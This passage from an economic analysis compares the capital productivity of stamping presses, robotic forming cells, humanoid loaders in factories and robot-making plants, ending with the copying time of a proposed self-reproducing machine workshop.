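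| Equipment | Strokes or parts per minute |
|---|---|
| Strip-fed press for smaller parts | 60–90 |
| Miele appliance press | 24–45 |
| Schuler car-body line | 23 |
| BMW car-body line | 18 |
| Robotic forming cell, four hours per part | 0.004 |

While the cell forms one panel, BMW's line can stamp 4,320.

### What presses, cells and dies cost

ABB calls the press shop the most capital-intensive area of a car factory. Nissan's *New Extra-Large Press unveiled in UK plant* (2020) puts the cost of a press line in Sunderland at £52 million, which WardsAuto's *New Press Line Underscores Nissan's Commitment to U.K.* gives as $67 million. That includes a scrap-recycling system and upgrades to the equipment that cuts the blanks. The line can stamp 6.1 million panels a year, so it cost only about $11 per panel of annual capacity.

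An older line at the same plant cost £37 million and can stamp 2.5 million panels a year, according to Nissan's *5,200 Ton XL press starts production*. BMW spent over $200 million on a whole press shop in Spartanburg, including a 20,000-square-metre building. The shop can make more than 10,000 parts a day.

Smaller factories can buy a single press. Cooper and colleagues put the price of a new 1,100-ton hydraulic press at $2.5 million and assume that it is available for 4,000 hours a year. They timed a short run of truck hoods on a slightly smaller press at 170 seconds per hood. At that pace, a press running 4,000 hours a year could make about 85,000 parts.

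Machina Labs used to sell its forming cells for $3 million to $3.5 million, according to Mehr, but now keeps them and sells finished assemblies. A $3.5 million cell that runs 7,000 hours a year (80% of all hours) and takes four hours per panel makes 1,750 panels a year.

The table leaves out dies. The last column is an average over every hour of the year, and the older Nissan line's cost is converted at the newer line's exchange rate.

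| Equipment | Capital per part of annual capacity | Parts per hour per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan line, 2020 | $11 | 0.010 |
| Nissan line, older | $19 | 0.006 |
| Single hydraulic press | $30 | 0.004 |
| BMW press shop | $55 | 0.002 |
| Robotic forming cell | $2,000 | 0.00006 |

Even with the building included, BMW's presses make about 36 times as much per dollar as the robots. For the newer Nissan line, the ratio is about 180.

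Dies narrow this gap, but their prices are hard to determine. Mehr says friends at Tesla told him that a full set of dies for one of its first cars cost $120 million. According to ABB, a car body has several hundred metal parts, most of them pressed. If the set covered 300 parts, the dies cost an average of $400,000 per part, probably less for a small bracket and more for a hood. Bordeenithikasem and Raeisinia say that forming parts without dies can save more than $1 million per design, though their employer has a financial interest in the comparison.

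Zinc dies are far cheaper. Cooper and colleagues collected prices of $39,000 to $53,500 for sets that make car hoods, roofs, doors and fenders. These prices cover only the main forming stroke, not trimming. Zinc is easy to cast but soft, so a set is likely to need replacing after 1,000 parts.

### How long each takes to arrive

Nissan took 18 months to install its newer line, and BMW needed just under two years from preparing the site to stamping the first parts. The wait can be longer when counted from the order. Mercedes-Benz ordered two lines in 2016 (Autocar Professional, *Schuler to supply two press lines to Mercedes-Benz plants in Germany*, 2016) and planned to start them at the end of 2018 (Metalworking World Magazine).

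Once a press is in place, the only wait for a new product is for its dies. Mehr told The Robot Report that producing them takes at least three months, and up to a year for complicated parts. Cooper and colleagues put the time for a set of zinc dies at about three weeks, working two shifts. Around half of that time is spent designing the dies and trying them out, which includes grinding them by hand until the sheet no longer splits or wrinkles.

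A forming cell is quicker to obtain than a press line. When Mehr was building the first one, suppliers quoted six months to a year to deliver new equipment, so he bought used robots from a warehouse near Detroit for a tenth of the price. The current model fits in two shipping containers and can start work within days of reaching a new site. The company typically produces the first parts of a new design within a week, according to Machina Labs' *Capabilities*.

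### Accuracy and surface

When a tool releases a bent sheet, the metal partly returns to its earlier shape, which engineers call springback. Incremental forming also leaves stresses in the sheet that can distort it later. Supporting the sheet from behind reduces springback, according to *Evaluation of Incremental Forming of Sheet Metal with a Negative Die*. A full-size support is itself a die that somebody has to make, but Machina's second arm supports the sheet without one.

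The remaining errors are large for a car. Straight from forming, Machina's parts are accurate to within 1 millimetre or 0.3% of their longest dimension, whichever is larger. For a hood 1.5 metres long, that is 4.5 millimetres, about as wide as the gap between a hood and a fender. The company says it can get below a millimetre. Where a part needs them, it offers heat treatment and extra forming passes, though each extra pass adds to the hours per part.

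The tools also leave visible lines, which Machina removes by brushing or polishing. The company gives the average roughness of its formed surfaces as 3.2 micrometres or less and says the results have met strict requirements for polished surfaces. Pressed panels don't need this work because a toolmaker smooths the die once for all of them.

Stretching can also make the sheet much thinner. In a strength test that Bordeenithikasem and Raeisinia describe, an aluminium sheet thinned from 2 millimetres to 1. After heat treatment, the metal was stronger than the standard design values for that alloy, so thinning doesn't necessarily weaken the material itself. Designers still have to allow for the thinner sheet.

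Ford met similar problems in an earlier project. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Rapid Freeform Sheet Metal Forming Technology* (2018) shows a Mustang hood that Ford formed at 0.4 times full size. It lists stiffness, accuracy, consistency and surface finish among the remaining barriers, and a potential saving of up to 90% in the total cost of low-volume production.

### From missiles to show cars

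Most current work is for aircraft and weapons, which manufacturers build in small numbers from many different parts. In 2025 and 2026, Machina Labs had contracts with the US Air Force and worked with a large defence company on structures for missiles and hypersonic weapons. It also makes replacement panels for military aircraft, whose original dies may no longer exist. The planned 50-cell factory will start with missile structures and airframes, according to Axios' *Machina Labs plots huge robo-factory with $124 million raise* (2026).

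Machina's work on cars is at an earlier stage. Toyota has invested in the company and is working with it on customized body panels. *AI robot car body panels* (Woo, 2026) reports that Machina displayed a car body at the Los Angeles Auto Show in November 2026 whose panels took two and a half weeks to make. Mehr said conventional methods would have needed at least six months. That saves a lot of time on a single car, but if every panel took four hours, a plant that builds a car every minute would need 240 cells for each panel design.

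### The break-even volume

Let K be the cost of a robot cell, h the hours it takes to make a part and H the hours it works in a year. The cell makes H/h parts a year, so the capital required per part of annual output is K·h/H. With the figures above, that is $3.5 million × 4 / 7,000 = $2,000.

A press can make many products if workers change the dies between batches, which takes as little as three minutes on some lines, according to Schuler. Each product then needs only its share of the press, p per annual part, plus its own dies. If the dies cost D and the factory makes N parts a year, the total is p + D/N per annual part. The robot and the press need equal capital when

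N = D / (K·h/H − p)

A p of $20 is in the middle of the figures for Nissan's lines and the single hydraulic press. With dies at $400,000, the break-even volume is 400,000 / (2,000 − 20), or about 200 parts a year, which BMW's line could stamp in 11 minutes.

| Parts per year | Press and dies, capital per annual part | Robot cell, capital per annual part | Option needing less capital |
|---|---|---|---|
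| 50 | $8,020 | $2,000 | Robot, by a factor of 4 |
| 200 | $2,020 | $2,000 | About equal |
| 1,000 | $420 | $2,000 | Press, by a factor of 5 |
| 10,000 | $60 | $2,000 | Press, by a factor of 33 |
| 300,000 | $21 | $2,000 | Press, by a factor of 94 |

The stamping press has a much larger advantage over robots than any dedicated machine does in canning or electronics, but only for parts that sell in the hundreds of thousands, and it has no advantage at 50 parts a year.

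The break-even volume depends heavily on the less certain figures:

| Change | Break-even parts per year |
|---|---|
| None | 202 |
| Dies cost $1 million | 505 |
| Dies ten times cheaper ($40,000) | 20 |
| Robot twice as fast | 408 |
| Both: cheaper dies and faster robot | 41 |
| Robot cell costs $1.2 million | 601 |

The last row uses a lower figure because the cell probably costs less to build than its $3.5 million selling price. Mehr recalls that new robots cost about $200,000 each when the company started. Two would cost $400,000, and tripling that to cover everything around them, as with the reference arm, gives $1.2 million.

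Cheaper dies would matter mostly at small volumes. If AI made designing and testing dies so much cheaper that dies cost a tenth as much, robots would lose most of their current market, but making 300,000 of one door a year would take only about 6% less capital. Faster robots could compete at larger volumes, but doubling their speed would still leave them far too slow for mass production. To match the press at every volume, the $3.5 million cell would have to form a panel in 2.4 minutes, 100 times as fast as assumed here.

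### Owning a press for a few designs

The formula assumes that someone can use the rest of the press's time. A small manufacturer may have no other products and no neighbors to share with, so it has to pay for a whole press. Canning lines have the same problem. Suppose the manufacturer needs 1,750 panels a year, as many as one robot cell can make. The cell costs $3.5 million regardless of the number of designs. With dies at $400,000 per design, a $2.5 million press costs less than the cell for one or two designs and more for three or more. With zinc dies at $47,000 a set, the press costs less for up to 21. This comparison somewhat favors the press, because the robots also trim the panels.

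### When the design keeps changing

Mehr says robotic forming suits products that sell a few thousand units of each design a year, far more than the 200 calculated above. Much of the difference comes from how long the equipment stays useful. The break-even formula includes the capital in place at one time, but not the capital needed to replace it. A robot cell might last ten years and make dozens of designs, while a set of dies is useful only while its product is being made.

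If the robot cell and the press both last ten years, replacing them costs a tenth of their price each year, or $200 per part for the robot and $2 per part for the press. Dies for a design that changes every year add $400,000 a year. The robot and the press then have equal yearly replacement costs at about 2,000 parts a year (400,000 / 198), or about 5,000 if the dies cost $1 million. These volumes agree with Mehr's claim. If the design lasts five years, the $400,000 dies break even at about 400 parts a year.

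Zinc dies weaken the claim. A new $47,000 set every year would break even with the robot at about 240 parts a year. Even at several thousand parts a year, replacing the dies after every 1,000 parts adds only $47 per part, compared with the robot's $200. Zinc may be too soft for some aerospace alloys, but it looks better for ordinary car panels above a few hundred a year. The research institute Fraunhofer IWU, which offers incremental forming to manufacturers, recommends the process for 1 to 1,000 parts, a range closer to this result than Mehr's figure.

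Some methods use fewer dies and are still fairly quick. German, Clark and Roth (1999) found in *Economic Analysis of Hydro-Mechanical Sheet Metal Forming* that a process that needs a punch but no matching female die could be cost-effective for up to 60,000 parts a year. For simpler parts, a factory can cut the sheet with a laser or a punching machine. One manufacturer told The Fabricator that it usually switches to stamping at 6,000 parts a year, partly because larger orders would take up too much time on its flexible machines. Robotic forming competes with these methods as well as with the press, so its best market is complex parts that a customer needs quickly and in small numbers.

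## Loading fixtures and test stations: where another machine sets the pace

After a press stamps car parts, someone has to load them into the fixture that holds them for welding. Robot arms usually do the welding, but people still do much of the loading, and factories have now given some of it to humanoids. Loading suits a slow robot better than filling cans or placing chips does, because the loader often has to wait for another machine.

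### When a faster loader adds nothing

Suppose that a machine works on each part for m seconds, and that the loader needs l seconds to take out the finished part and put in the next one. With a single fixture, the loader and the machine have to take turns:

time per part = m + l

With a second fixture, the loader can fill one while the machine works on the part in the other. The slower of the two then sets the pace:

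time per part = the larger of m and l

If a tester with two fixtures takes 60 seconds per part, it tests 60 parts an hour whether a robot loads each part in 50 seconds or 5, so the cheaper robot gives more output per dollar. The same is true of a machine with one fixture if the rest of the line can't take parts any faster.

Speed becomes useful again when one loader serves several machines. If each machine needs a new part every T seconds, a loader can serve up to T/l of them. In the example, the fast robot could keep 12 testers busy and the slow robot only one. The fast robot would have to reach all 12, which is easier with tablet testers than with car-sized welding fixtures.

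### Sheet metal at BMW

Figure's previous model, the Figure 02, spent 11 months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg. According to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the robot took three sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed them in a welding fixture, each within 5 millimetres of the right position. Six-axis arms then welded them. The job allowed 84 seconds for the whole cycle, including 37 for loading.

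The robots worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday and loaded over 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours. At three parts per cycle, that is about 30,000 cycles, or one every 150 seconds, much slower than the required 84 seconds. The hours may include stoppages elsewhere on the line, so the robots didn't necessarily cause the slower pace. Figure's account gives the targets for loading time and accuracy (all three parts correctly placed in more than 99% of cycles) but not how often the robots met them.

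Assuming one robot did all the work, it loaded 72 parts an hour. That is 2.4 parts per hour per $1,000 at the low reference price for a humanoid and 0.48 at the high price. At the required pace, the figures would be 4.3 and 0.86.

BMW has since tried Figure's robots on another job in Spartanburg, moving components from containers into trolleys. In August 2026 its head of logistics, Ulrich Wieland, said the robots were still slower than people but improving quickly, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*.

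### One welding cell, two answers

Factories usually automate such loading with an industrial arm that has a gripper made for the parts. The arm also needs racks that hold each part in a known position, or cameras to find it. The $180,000 installed cost of the reference arm includes an allowance for this equipment.

Suppose the arm loads the fixture in 12 seconds, about a third of the humanoid's 37, and the cell contains four welding arms, which cost $720,000 at the same price per arm. When the humanoid loads the fixture, the 84-second cycle leaves 47 seconds for welding.

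If the line needs only one assembly every 84 seconds, the cell produces 43 an hour with either loader, and with the faster arm it waits 25 seconds each cycle. If the line can use everything the cell makes, the arm shortens the cycle to 59 seconds and raises output to 61 an hour.

| Loader | Cost of cell and loader | Assemblies per hour per $1,000, line needs one every 84 s | Assemblies per hour per $1,000, line takes everything |
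|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, low price | $750,000 | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| Humanoid, high price | $870,000 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| Arm with fixed gripper | $900,000 | 0.048 | 0.068 |

The humanoids match the arm's output with slightly less capital when the line sets the pace. Otherwise, the arm produces 19% more per dollar than the low-price humanoid and 38% more than the high-price one, because it gets more output from the welding equipment.

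Cutting the humanoid's price from $150,000 to $30,000 raises output per dollar by only 16%, because the welding arms cost so much more. But if the station needs three humanoids so that two can charge, as in Figure's parcel livestream, they cost $450,000 at the high price, and the arm is the better choice in both cases. At the low price, three humanoids would still cost half as much as the arm.

The humanoid also has to keep up with the line. If the robots themselves caused the 150-second average at BMW, the cell would make only 24 assemblies an hour. Even with a low-price humanoid, that is 0.032 assemblies an hour per $1,000 of capital, a third less than with the arm.

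### Tablet testers at Longcheer

AgiBot's G2, a wheeled humanoid robot, works at electronics manufacturer Longcheer's tablet factory in Nanchang, China. It picks up a tablet, places it in a test fixture and later sorts it as good or defective. AgiBot (2026) reports a throughput of up to 310 units an hour and a time of 19 to 20 seconds per operation.

A robot that needs 19 seconds per tablet can handle only 189 an hour. An earlier trial had a similar problem, with a G2 completing 2,283 tasks in eight hours, according to CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026). That is one task every 12.6 seconds.

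A six-day livestream from the factory in June 2026 helps explain the difference. AgiBot (2026) reports that several robots performed 64,828 tasks in just over 64 hours of operation. *China’s AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes* (Zhang, 2026) puts the number of tablets at more than 17,000, so the robots performed nearly four tasks per tablet.

| Reported figure | Per hour | What it probably covers |
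|---|---|---|
| One operation every 18–20 s | 180–200 operations | One robot |
| Up to 310 units an hour | 310 tablets | Several robots, at their peak |
| About 3,000 units a shift | 273 tablets, if a shift is 11 hours | Several robots, on average |
| 2,283 tasks in 8 hours | 285 tasks | Several robots, or one that handles more than one tablet at a time |
| 17,000 tablets in 64 hours | 266 tablets | All robots in the livestream |
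| 64,828 tasks in 64 hours | 1,013 tasks | All robots in the livestream |

The 310 an hour is thus probably the output of a group of robots, though the size of the group is less clear. Leitech (2026) cites AgiBot as saying that eight G2s had worked on the line for 105 days, but also quotes Li Long, who runs Longcheer's robot business, as saying that four were running. Eight fits the livestream better, because four robots taking 18 seconds per operation could perform only 800 operations an hour.

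With eight robots, each accounts for 33 tablets an hour. That is 1.1 tablets an hour per $1,000 at the low price and 0.22 at the high price. Crediting all 310 to one robot would make it look about nine times as productive.

AgiBot says the robots work at 80% to 90% of a person's efficiency. This doesn't reduce output as long as the testing machines set the pace, but Li told Zhang that matching people's pace while staying highly reliable is still the main problem.

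Fast arms could have an advantage here because testers are small enough for one arm to serve several. At four tasks per tablet, 310 tablets an hour require about 1,200 tasks an hour. If an arm needs 5 seconds per task, two arms costing $360,000 in total could do them all. Eight humanoids cost $240,000 at the low price and $1.2 million at the high price.

Our Today's *Chinese humanoid robots deployed on assembly lines for precision tasks* goes further and calls the job technically impossible for programmed automation. The robots can cope with tablets up to a centimetre out of place. That alone hardly rules out a robot arm, since chip mounters already use cameras to correct the position of each part, though over much smaller distances.

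### Brackets at Mercedes-Benz

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a Google DeepMind model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. The company tested it on Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid robots at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. The robots picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers with a 96% success rate, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026).

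The test shows that a general model can do useful factory work, but not how much it can do in an hour. Google DeepMind hasn't disclosed the number of attempts, the time per task or the pace of the line, as 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out.

A 96% success rate would be too low for most jobs that feed another machine. In a cell with an 84-second cycle, the robot would fail about every 35 minutes. If each failure stops the cell for two minutes, output falls by about 5%, and somebody has to be nearby to clear the fault. At the pace of the Longcheer livestream, a robot with the same success rate would fail 40 times an hour.

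The Longcheer robots did far better, with a success rate of 99.99%, or six or seven failures in six days. Early in the livestream, one robot lost contact with a tester, and two tablets ended up stacked. A person had to step in, and the robot resumed work at another station about two minutes later.

### Fabric at Aitu

Some humanoids are too slow even for a job that involves waiting. Aitu, a Chinese maker of sewing equipment, is developing wheeled humanoids that load cloth into automatic sewing machines. Its chief executive, Zhang Hanwen, estimates that they are 20% to 30% as efficient as a person, according to 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026). At a trade fair in May 2026, the robot took 10 seconds just to bring the cloth to the table, while the sewing that followed took almost no time.

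Suppose a worker loads a sewing machine in 10 seconds and a robot takes 40. If the machine has a second cloth holder, the robot can load one holder while the machine sews the cloth in the other, but the robot keeps up only if sewing takes at least 40 seconds. If sewing takes 10 seconds, either the machine stands idle three-quarters of the time or the factory needs four robots to replace one worker.

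Aitu nevertheless estimates that a robot could pay for itself in about 18 months, according to Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with a robot producing a quarter of a worker's output. By Leitech's figures for electronics factories, replacing a worker saves about 70,000 yuan a year. At that rate, a robot working three shifts at a quarter of a person's pace would save about 79,000 yuan in 18 months, so it would have to cost less than $12,000. Aitu's robots may have become faster in the weeks between the two estimates, or the company may expect a very low price.

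Robots can be faster than people at some tasks. Xinhua also describes a G2 that cut screw threads in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds each, compared with 18 seconds for a worker.

### Using the robot on the next job

Where speed doesn't matter, the strongest argument for a humanoid is that its owner can reuse it when the product changes. AgiBot says its robots need no custom tooling, that retraining them for a changed line takes at most four hours, and that the owner can reuse 95% of the equipment.

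An arm is also reusable, but much of the rest of its cell is not. The gripper, fixtures, programming and commissioning make up almost 60% of a typical robot cell's budget. If a new product requires all of them again, each change costs about $105,000 for the $180,000 reference arm. At AgiBot's 95% reuse figure, a change costs $7,500 for a high-price humanoid and $1,500 for a low-price one.

The table shows what a factory would spend over ten years if it changed products every two years, making four changes in all.

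| Loader | Ten-year spending |
|---|---|
| Arm, lasts ten years | $600,000 |
| High-price humanoid, lasts ten years | $180,000 |
| High-price humanoid, replaced every three years | $630,000 |
| Low-price humanoid, replaced every three years | $126,000 |

The advantage of reuse depends on how long the robot stays in use. Figure retired its Figure 02 fleet once the next model came out, although a commercial owner would probably keep its robots longer than a developer keeps early models. The estimate is also unfavorable to the arm, since a similar product may need only a new gripper and a few program changes.

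Quick installation, another selling point, applies mainly to later copies. AgiBot says it integrated its robots into Longcheer's line within 36 hours, but according to Leitech, the first robot took four months from arrival to full integration and the second took a week. Zhang reports that engineers fixed about 60 problems along the way, including sensor errors that made robots collide. Every new job still requires training by specialists. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of extra training for the Mercedes-Benz test greatly improved the model, and that it lost little performance on the real line (Song, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*).

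The preparation is much cheaper per robot if a factory installs hundreds of them for similar jobs. Longcheer plans to use nearly 1,000.

Prices could also fall further. AgiBot's co-founder Peng Zhihui expects its robots to cost less than 200,000 yuan ($27,500) in mass production, according to Lin-gang Special Area, the Shanghai district where the company has a factory. Leitech says a humanoid in an electronics factory currently costs 180,000 yuan a year in depreciation and maintenance, while the two workers it replaces would cost 140,000. At those figures, the robot never pays for itself. A 200,000-yuan robot that lasted three years would depreciate by about 67,000 yuan a year, so it would save money if maintenance cost less than 73,000 a year.

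### The same money for a faster machine

Edwards argues that a humanoid costing several hundred thousand dollars has to run around the clock to justify its price, and that a plant with enough work for that could get more throughput by spending the money on specialized equipment. Edwards is right about price, since a $300,000 humanoid needs more capital than the reference arm for the same output. A plant that runs one product on several shifts also gains less from a robot's ability to change jobs.

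Higher throughput is a less convincing reason to buy a faster loader for these stations. Extra speed is worth a lot in a welding cell if the line can take everything the cell makes, but it adds nothing if the cell has to wait for another machine. If a $30,000 humanoid can keep up with that machine, the plant has no reason to pay for a faster loader.

Simpler equipment may beat both a humanoid robot and a worker. At a South Carolina factory owned by the bearing maker Schaeffler, a humanoid called Digit carries 25-pound baskets of parts from a stamping press to a washing machine. Digit costs $10 to $25 an hour, compared with about $20 for a worker, according to IIoT World (2026). A conveyor could probably do the same job, but it would take up floor space, and the factory would have to rebuild it if the washer moved.

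According to Carscoops, Ben Armstrong, who studies manufacturing at MIT, told the New York Times that humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". General Motors is testing robots with arms and hands but no legs, which may be a sensible compromise for a robot that stands at one fixture all day.

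## Making robots and machine tools: Unitree, Fanuc and a self-copying workshop

An industrial base can double only as fast as it can make more equipment, so the capital needed to make robots and machine tools matters more for growth than the capital needed to fill cans or stamp car hoods. At first sight, making robots seems to take very little capital.

### Fifty dollars of machinery per robot

Josef Chen, founder of Kaikaku, toured Unitree's factory in Hangzhou in November 2026. In *I Toured Unitree's Factory. I'm More Bullish on the West Than Ever*, Chen (2026) describes the building where Unitree makes actuators, the motors that drive a robot's joints. The building had one or two new automated lines, and on the rest of the floor people operated old-fashioned machines that wind copper wire around motor cores. A Unitree video shows a humanoid doing assembly, but Chen points out that the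 company's prospectus calls this a pilot and describes assembly as "currently mainly manual".

Chen puts Unitree's machinery at about $1.7 million and its 2025 output at almost 32,000 robots, or about $50 of machinery per robot. The count is correct, but 26,032 of those robots were four-legged and only 5,716 were humanoids. Sales show a similar mix, with 33,294 four-legged robots and 5,632 humanoids from 2023 to 2025, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026).

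The difference matters because a humanoid cost Unitree about $9,000 to make and a four-legged robot about $1,900. Humanoids were 18% of the robots but half of the production cost. The $1.7 million is also the machinery's value after depreciation. The machinery cost $1.9 million to buy, or $61 per robot. Dividing that in proportion to production cost gives about $170 per humanoid, which is still only about 2% of what a humanoid cost to make.

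After paying for materials, Unitree had about 1.1 billion yuan left from its sales, 86 times what its machinery cost. Taken literally, these figures imply that the capital-output ratio, k, is 0.012 years and that the machinery could double in three days, which is absurdly fast.

### What the fifty dollars leaves out

Most of the missing capital belongs to suppliers. Unitree spent $117 million on materials in 2025. Less than 1% went on basic materials such as steel and aluminium, half on finished mechanical parts, and most of the rest on electronics, wiring and batteries. Unitree also pays other firms for some of its circuit-board assembly, plastic moulding, machining and motor winding, so the chip mounters and moulding machines belong to other companies. Unitree used only about 118 kilowatt-hours of electricity per robot, roughly what an average American home uses in four days.

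Leaving out suppliers' capital makes any final assembler's output per dollar of capital look very high. A company that bought complete robots and only added its logo would need almost no machinery.

The price of a part includes the value added by its maker and every earlier supplier, back to the mine. The materials in Unitree's 2025 robots cost about $83 million. If the whole supply chain has a k of 2 years, as in the factory example that introduced the growth formula, it needs $166 million of capital to make those materials.

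The $61 of machinery per robot made also leaves out the workers, whom robots would replace in an automated plant. Unitree spent 54 million yuan on direct labour, which pays for about 770 people at 70,000 yuan a year, Leitech's figure for an electronics worker. Unitree had only 516 employees, 184 of them researchers, so many of the assemblers must work for outside firms. Replacing each of the 770 with a humanoid would cost $23 million at the low price or $116 million at the high price. Adding only these robots to the machinery raises the capital per robot made from $61 to about $790 or $3,700.

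Unitree also rents all its buildings and holds large stocks of parts and finished robots. The table includes its 36,700 square metres of production, research and office space in Hangzhou at an assumed value of $500 per square metre.

| Capital | Total | Per robot made in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery, at purchase price | $1.9 million | $61 |
| Rented buildings | $18 million | $580 |
| Stocks of parts and robots | $54 million | $1,700 |
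| Low-price humanoids replacing workers | $23 million | $730 |
| Suppliers' capital | $166 million | $5,200 |
| Total | about $260 million | $8,300 |

Machinery is less than 1% of Unitree's total capital. With high-price humanoids, the capital per robot made is $11,200. Counting all capital instead of machinery alone cuts Unitree's output from 0.0019 to 0.000014 robots per hour per $1,000.

The robots were worth about $102 million at production cost, which gives a k of 2.6 years. With depreciation of 8% a year, the doubling time is 2.3 years instead of three days. Much of this result comes from the assumed k of 2 for suppliers, so it is not independent evidence of how fast robots could multiply. The true doubling time would also be longer if suppliers had to replace their own workers with robots.

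### Cheap hands and automatic lines

Unitree has little reason to buy more machinery because labour is only 8% of its production cost. According to Chen, the company expects a new motor line to cut the labour in each motor by 57% but the cost of one robot model by only 1.7%. Chen estimates that labour would be about 40% of the cost at American wages.

Cheap humanoid robots would keep labour costs low. A $30,000 robot that lasts three years costs $10,000 a year, about as much as the electronics worker. If it worked at a person's pace for the same hours, Unitree would have no more reason to buy the motor line than it has now.

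Higher volumes could change that. Unitree aims to make 75,000 humanoids and 115,000 four-legged robots a year within five years, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*. The company has budgeted about $86 million for a more automated factory. If that factory made all 190,000 robots, the investment would be about $450 for each robot made per year, though the factory may be meant to make only some of them.

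Its rival UBTECH opened a more automated factory in Liuzhou, in southern China, in September 2026. Automatic stations there drive more than 2,000 screws and other fasteners, apparently for each robot, according to Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026). UBTECH plans to finish a robot every ten minutes, a pace it has tested mainly in simulation. At that pace, it could meet its target of 10,000 robots a year with less than one shift a day.

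Suppose a humanoid needs ten seconds per screw. Driving 2,000 screws would take it five and a half hours, so keeping up would take 33 humanoids, which would cost $1 million in total at the low price or $5 million at the high price. The automatic stations produce more per dollar if they cost less than that.

### Fanuc's robots that build robots

Fanuc, a Japanese maker of robots and machine-tool controls, started much earlier and with far more machinery. In January 1981 it opened a $38 million plant where robots made other robots (Freitas and Merkle, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, 2004). Fanuc expected the plant to make $70 million of robots and other equipment in its first year with 100 people. It planned to reach $300 million a year with 200 people within five years, partly by using its own robots.

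The $70 million is sales, not value added. If purchased materials were half of it, the plant would have added $35 million a year, and k would be 1.1 years. This k leaves out suppliers' capital, as the $50 does for Unitree.

Replacing the plant's remaining people with 100 humanoids would raise the capital needed by only 2% to 11%. The plant cost roughly $135 million in today's money, and the humanoids would add $3 million at the low price or $15 million at the high price. At Unitree, by contrast, the humanoids would cost 12 to 60 times as much as the machinery.

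Fanuc ran the plant without people for one or two shifts out of three, which greatly raised its utilization.

But the 1.1 years was only the planned figure. The plant failed economically, and Fanuc eventually shut it. The company tried again in 1998 with a factory where a two-armed robot assembled smaller robots, using a vision sensor and six force sensors to correct for parts that were slightly out of place. Another section automatically assembled larger robots from parts in a computer-run warehouse. By 2002 Fanuc also had a robot cell that could machine parts for 72 hours unattended.

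Fanuc's robots could therefore assemble copies of themselves, but only if something else made the parts. Faster equipment made some of them, and Fanuc reported that an automatic system combining a robot and a lathe produced 320 robot-related parts an hour. Freitas and Merkle add that most robotic assembly at the time needed custom development for each product, and that people still did most jobs such as routing wires.

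In a government-backed study in the 1970s, other Japanese planners imagined a factory that could make about 2,000 different parts with ten workers instead of 750, and could even reproduce itself.

### A workshop that fits in a shed

*It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, applies that idea on a much smaller scale. The machine, called an Autofac, would be a 50-kilogram metal shed about a metre across. It would hold a 30-centimetre two-armed robot, a computer-controlled mill and lathe, a grinder, an oven for hardening steel, and tools for drawing wire and rolling sheet metal. AI software in a distant data centre would run it. The owner would supply steel castings, electronics and a few other inputs, and the Autofac would build a second one beside it.

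The author first estimates how long a machinist would need to build another full-size machine shop. The method is to take the price of all the tools, subtract the cost of the steel and treat the rest as wages. The answer is about a year, and a professional machinist agreed. The Autofac's own copying time is much shorter:

1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 0.1 years, or about five weeks

The first factor accounts for size. A machine that is a fifth as large in every dimension contains 1/125 of the metal. Its cutting tools, moving at normal speed, remove metal at 1/25 of the normal rate, so each job takes a fifth as long. The second accounts for working day and night. The last doubles the time because the author expects the robot to be clumsier than a person. At five weeks per copy, one Autofac becomes about a thousand in a year.

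The author calls the labour estimate too high because prices also cover transport, marketing and profit. But prices can also make the estimate too low. A machine-tool maker buys screws for a few cents each from a factory with very fast machines. A few cents pays for only a few seconds of a machinist's time, while making the screw on a lathe takes minutes. The estimate therefore leaves out suppliers' capital, as does the figure of $50 of machinery at Unitree.

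A more pessimistic guess in online discussion is that copying a machine shop would take about five years, even with purchased electronics, and that much of that time would be spent making repetitive parts such as screws.

### Ten thousand screws

A machinist making a screw on a lathe cuts a steel rod down to the right diameter, leaving a wider piece for the head, and then cuts the thread. Most of the metal may end up as scrap. A screw factory instead uses a cold header, which cuts off a short piece of wire and hits one end hard enough to spread it into a head. A thread roller then squeezes the piece between grooved dies, which press the thread into the metal without cutting any away.

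Suppose a machine shop contains 10,000 screws and each takes 3 minutes to make on a lathe. Making them all would take 500 hours, a quarter of a machinist's working year. A header and roller that make one screw a second, which is slow for such machines, would need less than 3 hours.

However, a workshop that has its own header and roller must copy them too. The table uses assumed times of 200 hours for copying them and 2,000 hours for everything except the screws. It also includes a lathe with a thread-rolling tool, which is part of the Autofac design and is assumed to cut the time per screw to 1 minute.

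| How the workshop gets its screws | Hours for screws and screw machines | Total hours per copy | Autofac's copying time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lathe | 500 | 2,500 | 6.5 weeks |
| Lathe with thread-rolling tool | 167 | 2,167 | 5.6 weeks |
| Header and roller in every workshop | 203 | 2,203 | 5.7 weeks |
| One header and roller per 100 workshops | 5 | 2,005 | 5.2 weeks |

Sharing one dedicated header and roller among 100 workshops cuts the copying time by a fifth compared with the plain lathe. If every workshop has its own pair, the saving is smaller, and the simple rolling tool does slightly better. Copying a header and roller for each workshop would be worthwhile only if each needed more than 4,000 screws, or more than 12,000 if it already had the rolling tool.

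Growth soon solves this problem. Even if each copy takes 6.5 weeks, one workshop becomes more than 100 within a year, which is enough to share a header.

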